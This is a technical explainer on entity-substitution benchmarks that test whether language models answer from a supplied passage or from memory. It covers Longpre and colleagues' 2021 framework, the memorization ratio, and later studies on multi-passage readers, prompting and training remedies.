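# Entity-substitution benchmarks for conflicts between a passage and a language model's memory

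## What a swapped answer entity is meant to test

An entity-substitution benchmark tests what a language model does when a passage in its prompt contradicts what it learned in training. Researchers start with a question and a passage that contains the answer. They replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, date or number, leave the rest unchanged, and ask the question again. If the model gives the new answer, it has used the passage, whereas the original answer means it has fallen back on its training. Researchers have run such tests since 2021, first on models trained only for question answering and later on general-purpose ones, to find out how much a model's answers depend on the documents it receives.

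### Two sources for one answer

In the simplest form of machine question answering, the program must find the answer in a paragraph supplied with the question. Open-domain question answering is harder because the program must also find the paragraph. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) divided this task between two components in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*. A retriever searched more than five million Wikipedia articles and returned five. A reader, a neural network trained on questions paired with paragraphs, then selected the span of words most likely to be the answer. This kind of reader can only copy its answer, right or wrong, from the retrieved text.

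Models that write their answers freely have no such restriction, and they may not need the text at all. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained Google's T5 language model to answer questions without a passage, which they called closed-book answering. Answering with a source to consult is open-book. Their best version, with about 11 billion parameters, correctly answered 35.2% of Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, and 61.6% of TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. These answers could only have come from the model's trained weights. The knowledge a model draws on in this way is called its parametric knowledge, or more loosely its memory, while the information in the prompt's passage is called contextual knowledge.

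Most systems that answer from documents now combine retrieved passages with a language model's memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The paper's retriever searched 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia and passed the best matches to a language model, which took them and the question as input and wrote an answer.

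A retrieval-augmented model can answer correctly because it already had the knowledge or because it used the evidence, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out. If the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, it clearly came from the model's memory. The system that Lewis and colleagues built got 11.8% of such cases right on Natural Questions, where a system that could only copy from the documents would have scored zero. *Self-RAG* (2023) reports that between 15% and 20% of the correct answers from Alpaca and Llama 2, two model families from that year, did not appear in the passages they were given. But when the passage contains the answer and the model also knows it, the output looks the same whichever source produced it.

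The problem persists in better models, which know more. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports up to 52% accuracy without any passage on HotpotQA, a widely used benchmark for systems that search documents. A company that buys a system to answer from its own files expects an answer from those files or an admission that they don't contain one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) warns that a test built on public facts can mark a system correct when it substitutes general knowledge without disclosing it.

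Comparing closed-book with open-book scores shows that passages raise average accuracy over a whole dataset. It doesn't show whether the model relied on the passage or its memory for a question it could answer from either. To find that out, researchers have to change the passage and see whether the answer changes.

### From Germany to Taiwan

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, illustrated the method with a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War. The passage states that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, more than two years after the war began. The model answers "Germany", which it could have read in the passage or remembered. Then "Germany" becomes "Taiwan" in the passage, and the rest of the wording, including the date, stays the same. In the illustration, the model still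 answers "Germany".

Longpre and colleagues write an item as a question *q*, an answer *a* and a passage *c*. Entity substitution turns (*q*, *a*, *c*) into (*q*, *a′*, *c′*), where *c′* is the same passage with every mention of *a* replaced by *a′*. Here the original answer *a* is Germany and the substitute *a′* is Taiwan. The question does not change, so if the model's answer changes, the swap is the likely reason.

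"Taiwan" is better evidence than "Germany" about whether the model used the passage. It is close to proof that the model did, since hardly anyone would come up with that answer otherwise. "Germany" shows that the model drew on memory, because the swapped passage no longer contains the word. But it doesn't show that the model ignored the passage, which still describes a declaration of war by the United States in April 1917, a strong clue to the original answer.

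Changing the names in a text to see what a program relies on was already an established technique. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) replaced the names in news stories with shuffled markers such as "ent381", so that a program could find the answer only in the story. In *Globally Normalized Reader*, Raiman and Miller (2017) swapped entities for others of the same type to make extra training data. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) put names of various national origins into news text and found that programs for labelling names did worse on Vietnamese and Indonesian names than on American ones. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar method, the contrast set, for language tasks generally. Experts edit a test item by hand,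 as little as possible, so that the correct answer changes. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items.

Replacing a name with a marker like "ent381" prevents a model from using its memory of the entity, whereas replacing it with another real name makes the passage conflict with that memory. *MemoReason* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a growing share of the entities in documents with fictitious ones. Current models became less accurate as the share rose to 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Unfamiliar names alone would not produce this dip. *MemoReason* attributes the extra errors in half-altered documents to conflict between the invented claims and the model's memory of entities it still recognizes.

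### When a swap creates a conflict

Longpre and colleagues used the general term knowledge conflicts. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, gave the Germany and Taiwan case a narrower name, context-memory conflict, in which the passage supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another. An inter-context conflict occurs when two passages in the same prompt contradict each other. An intra-memory conflict occurs when a model, given no passage, gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Researchers still use these categories, as in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026).

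By this definition, a swapped passage does not always create a conflict. A model that never learned whom the United States fought has no remembered answer for "Taiwan" to contradict. Xu and colleagues therefore advise testers to select, for each model, the part of a dataset that matches what the model knows. Testers usually check this by first asking every question closed-book, meaning without a passage. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly this way.

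How many items pass this check depends on the dataset. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports closed-book accuracies between 73.0% and 92.8% on CounterFact, a set of simple facts with false alternatives, but only between 39.4% and 61.2% on ConflictBank, a large collection of conflicts from 2024. Each tested model therefore lacked the correct answer to roughly four to six in ten ConflictBank items. If such items stay in the test, the model will often give the substitute answer without overriding anything it remembered, and it will look more faithful to its passages than it is.

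Longpre and colleagues used a different filter, keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage. This removes questions the model cannot handle, but a model can pass by reading the passage, without remembering the answer. There was good reason to expect the model to remember answers to questions from its training data, but for new questions this filter is a weaker test of memory than a closed-book check.

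### Counting the answers

Each answer to a swapped passage falls into one of three groups: the original answer, the substitute answer, or neither. Longpre and colleagues summarized the outcome in a single number, the memorization ratio. With *p<sub>o</sub>* for the share of original answers and *p<sub>s</sub>* for the share of substitute answers, it is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

This measure excludes answers that are neither the original nor the substitute. The retention rate, *p<sub>o</sub>*, is instead the share of original answers among all answers.

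Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions on swapped passages. It gives the original answer 150 times, the substitute 450 times and something else 400 times. Its memorization ratio is 150 / (150 + 450), or 25%, and its retention rate is 150 / 1,000, or 15%. A second model that gives the original answer 50 times, the substitute 150 times and something else 800 times has the same memorization ratio, but its retention rate is only 5%.

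| | Original | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 150 | 450 | 400 | 25% | 15% |
| Second model | 50 | 150 | 800 | 25% | 5% |

The two models have the same memorization ratio but behave differently. The first gives the passage's answer in 45% of cases. The second does so in only 15%, and in 80% of cases its answer matches neither source. The retention rate distinguishes the models, but taken alone, the second model's 5% could be mistaken for excellent reading, when the model has mostly stopped giving either answer. The retention rate equals the memorization ratio times the share of answers that match either source (0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for the first model, 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for the second). Readers can compute both measures if a study publishes all three counts, but not if it publishes only the ratio. The second model's ratio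 is also based on 200 answers, compared with 600 for the first, so its sampling error is about 1.7 times as large.

Which answers count as "neither" depends partly on the scoring rule. Longpre and colleagues used exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the expected one, apart from trivial differences such as capitalization. This rule can reject correct answers from models that write freely. Roberts and colleagues had already checked by hand 150 closed-book answers that exact match had marked wrong. They found that 20 differed from the expected answer only in phrasing ("April 15th" for "April 15", for example), and another 20 belonged to questions whose list of accepted answers was incomplete. A more lenient rule would move some answers out of "neither" and into the other two groups. This would change the same model's memorization ratio unless the moved answers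 were split between those groups in the same proportion as the answers already there.

### Two readings of a high ratio

A high memorization ratio can count against a model or in its favour, depending on what one thinks the passage deserves.

Longpre and colleagues treated answering from memory instead of the passage as a failure to read. People expect a system that retrieves documents to answer from them. If it repeats its training instead, they cannot trace the answer to a source, and the system will keep giving outdated answers after the documents change. Shaier and colleagues hold a strict version of this view, that a relevant passage should always take priority over memory because the world keeps changing. They mention medicine, where new treatments often arise, as a field in which flexibility may matter more than knowing many facts.

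On the other hand, the United States did not declare war on Taiwan in 1917. A well-informed person who read that it did would suspect a mistake, and a model that answers "Germany" is correct. Longpre and colleagues conceded the point for swaps that replaced an answer with one of the wrong type, such as a person with an organization. In those cases, they wrote, a model "may have good reason to doubt the quality of information". The Taiwan passage replaces a country with a place of the same type, but it's hard to see why that should make it much more believable.

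There is also evidence from unaltered passages that memory is sometimes the better source. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), retrieval turned a right answer from GPT-3 into a wrong one on 10% of questions. The top document contained the correct answer in only 14% of those cases, compared with 42% overall. Retrieval corrected a wrong answer on another 17% of questions, and the top document contained the correct answer in 88% of those cases. Relying on memory helps when the document is bad and hurts when it is good, and this pattern does not depend on the age of GPT-3, which is long out of date.

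Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to two different causes of conflict. A model's training may be out of date, in which case the passage is right, or the passage may contain misinformation, in which case the memory is right. They found that some proposed remedies favour the passage and others favour memory, because researchers had not said which situation they had in mind. They consider it undesirable for a model to follow either source unconditionally. Entity substitution cannot settle which source a model should follow, because the same Taiwan passage can stand for an update in one study and a falsehood in another. The answer "Germany" is also scored the same way whether the model failed to detect "Taiwan" or detected it and overrode it.

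According to Xu and colleagues, some researchers would rather have the system give both answers and let the user decide. If a model named Germany and added that the passage gives Taiwan, its response would not exactly match either answer, so the memorization ratio would exclude it.

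## 2021: the first substitution framework and what it found in fine-tuned readers

Longpre and colleagues made their swapped passages with a program, which let them test readers on far more items than people could have edited by hand. The program started from datasets that pair every question with a passage containing the answer, and worked in two stages.

### Finding an answer and replacing it

The first stage selected questions whose answer is a named entity. The open-source language package spaCy found the named entities in the text, sorted them by type and linked them to entries in Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. The framework kept only questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or location, so it excluded questions about why something happened.

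In the second stage, the program replaced every mention of the answer with a substitute. Longpre and colleagues wrote four rules for choosing the substitute, which they called policies. They illustrated the policies with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage that describes large gates in the clouds, guarded by Saint Peter, who keeps the keys to the kingdom.

Corpus substitution, the main test, replaces the answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, so that the passage describes the fashion designer Mary Quant as guarding the gates. Popularity substitution uses an entity of the same type from Wikidata, such as John Wayne, whose Wikipedia page gets a chosen number of views per month. Type-swap substitution uses an answer of the wrong type, such as the United Nations, to test how a reader handles nonsense. Alias substitution uses another name for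 the same entity, here Simon Peter. Because an alias doesn't contradict the original answer, this policy serves as a control that measures how much the reader's answers change when only the wording of a name changes.

The researchers then graded 80 to 100 Natural Questions items per policy themselves.

| Policy | Guard of the gates | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
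| Popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Alias | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Type swap | the United Nations | 16% | – |

For fluency, the grader judged whether the substitute fitted the passage grammatically. For correctness, the grader read the question and the passage and highlighted the answer, and the item passed if this matched the expected answer. Neither rating measures whether the passage is believable, so a passage in which Mary Quant holds the keys to the kingdom can pass both. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, later objected that leftover clues of this kind may make swapped passages easy for a model to detect and ignore.

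With so few items, each correctness rating has a margin of error of roughly six to nine percentage points, so the order of the three more fluent policies could be due to chance. Still, the graders failed to pick the expected answer in 18% of corpus-swapped passages and 9% of unaltered ones, so a model shouldn't be expected to give the substitute every time.

Some of the trouble arises because the entity types are too coarse to keep every swap sensible. In one published example, "Hodgson" replaces the Houston Astros as the Yankees' opponent. In another, "1000 sq metres" replaces 3.2 million as the number of farmers in the United States. Longpre and colleagues suggested using finer types to improve the method.

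### The readers and the test questions

The researchers tested two kinds of reader, both general language models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on question answering. The first, T5, writes its answer freely. They set up the second, Facebook's RoBERTa, to mark a span of words in the passage, so it could only copy its answer.

Each T5 training example paired a question with the passage ranked highest by a retriever, dense passage retrieval (DPR), which converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match. The top-ranked passage often did not contain the answer. RoBERTa answers by marking a span in the passage, so Longpre and colleagues trained it only on passages that contained the answer. At test time they did not use the retriever, and every reader received either the dataset's own passage or the swapped version of it. They gave each reader one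 passage, where many systems of the time gave several, to keep the reader's behaviour separate from the retriever's. They left multi-passage readers to later studies.

They trained one T5 reader on Natural Questions and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. They then tested each reader on questions from its own training set, new questions from the same dataset, and questions from the other dataset. The development set of Natural Questions (the part held back for testing) shares many similar questions and answers with the training set, so they split the new questions into those whose answer also occurs somewhere in the training set, called answer overlap, and those whose answer does not.

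The table gives the results for corpus substitution. It covers only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original passage.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | its training questions | 20% | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| | new questions, answer in training set | 17% | 47% | 36% | 27% |
| | new questions, answer not in training set | 1% | 61% | 38% | 2% |
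| | NewsQA | 5% | 52% | 42% | 9% |
| NewsQA | its training questions | 75% | 5% | 20% | 94% |
| | new questions, answer in training set | 41% | 7% | 52% | 86% |
| | new questions, answer not in training set | 17% | 13% | 70% | 58% |
| | Natural Questions | 5% | 33% | 62% | 13% |

Changing one name in the passage made the Natural Questions reader fail to give the passage's answer in 39% to 53% of cases. The NewsQA reader did far worse: on its own training questions, it gave the original answer 75% of the time and the substitute only 5%. Both readers answered from memory most often on questions they had trained on, and much less often when the answer had never appeared in training.

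On the new NewsQA questions with unseen answers, the memorization ratio of 58% excludes 70% of the reader's answers. Longpre and colleagues confused this ratio with the retention rate on their conference poster, where they wrote that models repeated the original answer 29.5% of the time on Natural Questions. The 29.5% is the unrounded memorization ratio on training questions, and the retention rate was 20%.

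*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) misreads the 2021 study more seriously. It attributes to the study a single average rate at which seven models ignored the passage, but the study reports no such average. The same number appears there with other meanings, including the share of *substitute* answers in the first two rows above, where the reader had followed the passage. An average would be of little use anyway, because the share of original answers ranges from 1% to 75%.

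### What made readers fall back on memory

The most informative experiment varied the passages used to train T5. Longpre and colleagues trained readers on the 10th, 20th, 50th or 100th passage in the ranking instead of the top one. They did the same with TF-IDF, an older retriever that matches words and gives rare ones more weight. They trained one more reader on the dataset's own passages, which always contain the answer. They tested all the readers on the Natural Questions development set.

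| Training passage | Contains the answer | Original answers in the test | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | always | 3% | 4% |
| DPR, 1st | 35% | 13% | 20% |
| DPR, 10th | 9% | 36% | 57% |
| DPR, 100th | 5% | 51% | 77% |
| TF-IDF, 1st | 11% | 31% | 47% |
| TF-IDF, 10th | 6% | 33% | 50% |
| TF-IDF, 100th | 3% | 43% | 66% |

When a reader trains on a passage that lacks the answer, it can only produce the answer by recalling or guessing it. With DPR's top passages, this happened for roughly two questions in three. Training therefore rewarded answering from memory, which the test counted as a failure. A reader whose training passages always contained the answer hardly ever answered from memory. Something else about the passages must matter too, because TF-IDF's 100th passages contained the answer even less often than DPR's but led to a lower ratio. Poor retrieval might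 also explain why the NewsQA reader relied on memory so much more than the other one, but Longpre and colleagues gave no retrieval figures for NewsQA.

RoBERTa's ratio was 0% on Natural Questions and 1% on NewsQA. These figures are little evidence of whether it relies more on the passage or its memory, because it could only copy its answer from the passage, and the program had removed the original answer.

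Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 in four sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). On training questions and on new questions with familiar answers, the memorization ratio rose with model size, from under 15% to at least 50%, with no sign of levelling off. On questions with unfamiliar answers, it rose only in the largest models.

The experiment measured larger models' stronger preference for memory only in readers trained on retrieved passages, where a large memory helps. It had no matching series for readers trained on passages that always contain the answer, so it doesn't show that a large model trained that way would also prefer its memory. The trend has not carried over to current general-purpose models, at least in simple tests. When Jeripity Venkata put a single contradicting sentence before each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet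 4.6 gave the sentence's answer in 99.1% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 98.4%. The comparison is rough because a single blunt sentence is a different test from a passage with a substituted entity.

To study the effect of a substitute's popularity, Longpre and colleagues used only questions about people. They sorted the people in Wikidata into five equal groups by page views and made five versions of each passage, with one substitute from each group. When the original answer had appeared in training, the more popular the substitute was, the more likely the reader was to give it as the answer. With obscure substitutes, the reader more often gave the original answer or a third one. Popularity predicted much less when the original answer had not appeared in training.

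This experiment varied the fame of the replacement entity, but the fame of the question's subject may matter as well. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) tested whether models rely more on memorized capitals for countries that appeared more often in their training data. It found this pattern in only 17 of 31 models.

Type swaps gave the most lopsided results. If the original answer was a date or a number and the substitute was a name, the memorization ratio was at least 83%. If the original answer was a name, the reader accepted a mismatched substitute more often. A plausible reason is that "the United Nations" cannot answer a "when" or "how many" question. Longpre and colleagues saw this as a partial, accidental protection against people who plant obvious falsehoods in a document collection. But the protection depended on memory, since the ratio stayed low for every pair of types when the answer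 was not in the training set.

### Answers that matched neither entity

Roughly a third or more of the Natural Questions reader's answers were neither the original nor the substitute, although the reader had answered all of these questions correctly before the swap. Longpre and colleagues labeled these answers "Other" and read 40 of those that followed corpus substitution.

Of the 40 answers, 19 were invented and did not appear in the passage. For example, after the program changed the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" from "The Crazy Chicken" to "Chile", the reader answered "the oiled bird". Another seven were unrelated words from the passage. Five were correct in a way that the scoring did not allow for. In one case, the program replaced Abby's first college with "Canberra", and the reader named Georgia State University, where the passage says she took her master's degree.

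Exact-match scoring misclassified eight of the remaining nine answers. Five were versions of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", and three were versions of the original, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". If the sample is typical of the reader's training questions, reclassifying these answers would raise the original answers from 20% to about 22.5% and the substitutes from 47% to about 51%. The ratio would barely change, from 30% to just under 31%.

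The alias control helps explain the rest. When "Simon Peter" replaces "Saint Peter", the passage keeps its meaning, and either name is a correct answer. Even so, 16% of the reader's answers to its training questions matched neither name, about half the rate after corpus substitution. In a sample of 40 such answers, 16 reworded the original answer, but 11 were unrelated words from the passage and six were invented. So corpus substitution does some of its damage simply by changing a familiar name, which can cause errors even without a conflict of knowledge.

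RoBERTa had the same problem in a milder form. Between 15% and 19% of its answers on Natural Questions and 27% on NewsQA matched neither entity. It usually marked an unrelated part of the passage, but in four of 40 sampled cases it marked some form of the original answer. RoBERTa can only copy text from the passage, so the substitution program had most likely missed a variant of the name, such as a short form.

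Longpre and colleagues also measured the readers' confidence as the probability that a reader assigns to its own answer. They counted how often the Natural Questions reader was more confident with the original passage than with the swapped one. If swaps had no effect on confidence, the figure would be near 50%. It was 74.2% for training questions and 64.1% for new questions with unfamiliar answers.

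This suggested letting the system decline to answer when its confidence is low, but the researchers pointed out that this only replaces wrong answers with missing ones. It would also work least well when the reader repeated an answer from training. On training questions, confidence fell after the swap for 87.1% of the answers that matched neither entity, but for only 63.3% of the original answers. Measuring the drop also requires both versions of a passage, and a system in use has only one.

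### Training readers on swapped passages

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues proposed adding swapped passages to the training data. They took the Natural Questions training set with its DPR passages and, for each passage that contained a replaceable answer, added a corpus-swapped copy with the substitute as the correct answer. This enlarged the training set by a quarter. A reader that gives the original answer is wrong on every added example, so training favors using the passage.

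| Test questions | Memorization ratio, before → after | Exact match on original passages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| Natural Questions, new, answer in training set | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| Natural Questions, new, answer not in training set | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The ratio fell to almost zero in every case. Accuracy on unaltered passages dropped by six points for questions the reader had trained on, where reciting remembered answers had worked well, and rose for all the others. The gains of 7.1 points on unfamiliar answers and 4.4 on NewsQA are the better evidence for the method, because they show that the reader also improved on ordinary passages with no substitutions.

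It's less clear that the swaps themselves caused the fall in the ratio. DPR's top passage contained the answer about 35% of the time. Adding swapped copies worth a quarter of the training set, all containing their answer, would raise that to around 48% (60 passages in 125). The retrieval experiment had found that readers rely less on memory when their training passages contain the answer more often. A comparison with the same number of extra, unswapped passages could have separated the two effects, but Longpre and colleagues did not report one. They also measured the fall on swaps made by the same program as the training examples, which is the easiest case for the remedy. And a reader that learns to accept implausible answers, such as Mary Quant at the gates of heaven, has presumably lost any protection its memory gave against planted falsehoods.

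The method is still in use. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a training set of 99,094 swapped examples from TriviaQA and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Like the original, their program uses spaCy, but with eight entity types instead of five. It discarded 43.3% of the questions it started with, nearly two-thirds of them because the answer matched no named entity.

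More types have not made the swaps much more believable. In one of Ju and colleagues' examples, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the same passage mentions the Amritsar White Sox. All 200 items in a random sample passed their automatic checks, but these cover things such as whether the substitute is present and the original is gone, not whether the passage makes sense or is grammatical. The sample also came only from the SQuAD half. One of the printed examples from the TriviaQA half still names the Maldives in the sentence where Sri Lanka should have replaced it.

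### How much the readers knew

The filter did not include a closed-book check, so for new questions the share of original answers depends both on how many of the answers a reader has in memory and on how often it follows its memory over the passage. For example, the 1% of original answers on new questions with unseen answers could come from a reader that can answer 5% of those questions closed-book and follows its memory in one out of five real conflicts, or from one that can answer 50% and does so in one out of fifty.

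The same doubt applies to the result on model size. Suppose two models both keep the original answer in 60% of the cases where they know it and otherwise give the substitute. A small model that knows 20% of the answers would have a memorization ratio of 12%, and a large one that knows 80% would have a ratio of 48%. This difference is close to the rise that Longpre and colleagues measured between their smallest and largest readers, yet both models in the example have the same preference for memory. Large models probably do remember more of the answers to questions from the training set, which may explain at least some of the measured rise.

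A closed-book test of the same readers would have settled much of this. Xie and colleagues later started with such a test and built each contradiction around the model's own answer.

Swapped Natural Questions items became a standard test set under the name NQ-Swap. *AdaCAD* (2024) credits it to Longpre and colleagues and gives its size as about 4,000 items, while *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) lists 4,746. The same doubt applies to NQ-Swap results unless each new model is given a closed-book check.

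## 2022 and 2023: several passages, prompted models and remedies tested on swapped passages

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the 2021 test with up to 100 passages per question instead of one, and the readers almost stopped answering from memory. Other researchers moved from fine-tuned readers to prompted general-purpose models. Researchers also began using swapped passages to test methods for making models follow their documents.

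### Up to a hundred passages

Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of reader. Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), an extension of T5, encodes each passage separately with the question, then generates an answer from all of them at once. The RAG model from Lewis and colleagues computes an answer's probability from each passage separately and then combines the results, so it cannot relate passages to each other. After the retriever had chosen the passages, a program replaced every occurrence of the answer entity in them. As in 2021, the test covered only questions that the reader had answered correctly before the swap.

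| Dataset | Reader | Passages | Answer retrieved | Original | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | FiD | 1 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| | RAG | 5 | 62.5% | 11.6% | 63.7% | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| | FiD | 5 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 44.2% | 4.8% |
| | FiD | 20 | 83.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| | FiD | 100 | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |
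| TriviaQA | FiD | 1 | 67.1% | 20.6% | 38.6% | 40.8% | 34.8% |
| | FiD | 100 | 87.9% | 4.9% | 52.6% | 42.5% | 8.5% |

With 100 passages, FiD's memorization ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. Readers used memory more when the retriever found the answer less often, which agrees with the 2021 experiment on training passages. The number of passages in the test mattered less. A FiD reader trained with 100 passages but tested with only one had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions.

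With five passages each, RAG's ratio was about three times FiD's. RAG's weaker retriever can't fully explain this, because the one-passage FiD reader had even worse retrieval but a slightly lower ratio than RAG. Chen and colleagues suggest that reading the passages jointly makes a model less likely to answer from memory.

The low ratios make FiD look better than it was. With 20 passages, it gave the original answer only 1% of the time, but about half of its answers matched neither entity. The researchers also did not check whether FiD remembered the original answers. A closed-book T5 model they trained disagreed with FiD on 71% of all Natural Questions items, so many of the swapped passages may not have contradicted anything in FiD's memory.

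Retrieved documents seldom all contain the same error, so Chen and colleagues also ran tests in which they altered only some of the passages. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item mentioned the answer. When the program changed a random half of those, FiD gave the original answer in 52% of cases and the substitute in 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. The researchers concluded that reader models use memory to break ties between documents.

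Memory may not be the only reason FiD favors the original answer, which also fits the surrounding text better than a random name does. This preference weakened when the alternative was more realistic, such as an answer from an older version of Wikipedia. Altering a random quarter of the passages containing the answer changed FiD's response in 8% of cases, while altering the highest-ranked quarter changed it in about 30%.

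### Prompts in place of training

In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) ran the test on GPT-3, using examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. They first asked it 36,000 Natural Questions items closed-book and kept only the 21,188 it answered correctly, which removed the main doubt about the 2021 results. They then gave it swapped passages, preceded by 16 worked examples in which the correct answer was the substitute.

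GPT-3 gave the original answer in 4.5% of cases and the substitute in 85.4%, a memorization ratio of 5%. On SQuAD questions, it gave the original in 7.1% and the substitute in 84.8%. Si and colleagues compared these results with T5's from 2021, but they mixed up two of T5's figures. They list 33% as its share of substitute answers, but that was the share of answers that matched neither entity. The correct figure was 47%. GPT-3 still did much better than T5, although it had 16 examples showing which source to follow and T5 had no such help.

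The effect of model size also reversed, with the larger model giving the substitute answer more often. In an earlier generation of GPT-3, the version with 175 billion parameters gave the original answer 7.2% of the time and the substitute 57.9% of the time, compared with 14.8% and 40.0% for the version with 6.7 billion.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, studied how much the wording of the prompt matters. They tested four prompts on a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, using known items from Natural Questions. The base prompt contained only the passage and the question. The second added "based on the given text" to the question, and the third began with an instruction to read the passage and answer from it. The fourth attributed the passage to a man named Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The researchers ran each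 prompt without examples, with examples that used original passages, and with examples that used swapped ones.

| Prompt | Ratio, no examples | Ratio, original examples | Ratio, swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Instruction | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

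The same model's ratio on the same questions ranged from 3% to 53%, depending on the prompt. Examples with original passages made it rely more on memory, probably because memory and passage agree in them, so they don't indicate which one the user wants. Without examples, the ratio for Llama-2-7B-chat, a much smaller model, fell similarly, from 44.6% with the base prompt to 15.1% with the combined one.

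In one of the published cases, the passage replaces Lady Gaga with the singer Bosco as the headliner of a Super Bowl halftime show but still mentions "her" album *Joanne*. The base prompt produced "Lady Gaga", and the opinion prompt produced "Bosco". Both answers are correct for their prompts, because Lady Gaga did perform and the opinion prompt is about who Bob thinks performed. Some of the 35% under the base prompt may therefore reflect an unclear request rather than a failure to read the passage.

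Zhou and colleagues also clarified the effect of model size. Among four OpenAI models, the smallest could answer 121 of the test questions closed-book and the largest 2,773. The ratio generally fell with size when they tested each model only on questions it could answer closed-book, but rose on the full set because larger models had more answers to remember. The same may have happened with T5 in 2021.

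The prompts did little harm on the original passages, where the share of correct answers fell from 92.1% with the base prompt to 90.5% with the combined one. This was an easy test, since the model already knew these answers and the passages confirmed them. A separate test on recent news questions is better evidence that the prompts did more than encourage copying. When the documents did not contain the answer, which was the case for only about 50 questions, the model correctly chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the base prompt and 87.8% with the combined one.

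### Asking for both answers

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, avoided the choice between sources by training T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. They extended the training remedy of Longpre and colleagues, so that each question could appear with four kinds of passage. For the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the target answers were:

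| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original, about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Swapped, about Brazil | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None | unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Unrelated, about a Hindu epic | unanswerable | Ukraine |

On 1,365 swapped passages, the 11-billion-parameter model's passage answer was correct 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a reader trained only on original passages. A model trained on the same data to give a single answer scored 85.0%, so the improvement came from the added examples, not the paired format. The paired format makes disagreements between the two answers visible, but this also depended on the full mix of examples. The two answers were identical on 18.5% of swapped passages for the full model, 92.5% for a model trained without the "unanswerable" examples, and 99.7% for one trained without swaps.

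The model still mixed the two sources. After the program replaced Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model named Remak in both its passage answer and its memory answer. The memory answer was also correct 44.7% of the time when the model read a swapped passage, but only 31.1% when it had no passage. This is harder to explain if the memory is separate, because a passage with a false answer should not improve recall. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model picks up hints from the rest of the text, such as a moon landing in which "Freddie Highmore" takes the first step.

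The model also did better on swapped passages (84.9%) than on original ones (78.1%). Neeman and colleagues acknowledge that it may recognize the altered text as slightly unnatural. If so, it partly learned to spot the program's edits, which would not help it with documents written by people.

### Subtracting what the model remembers

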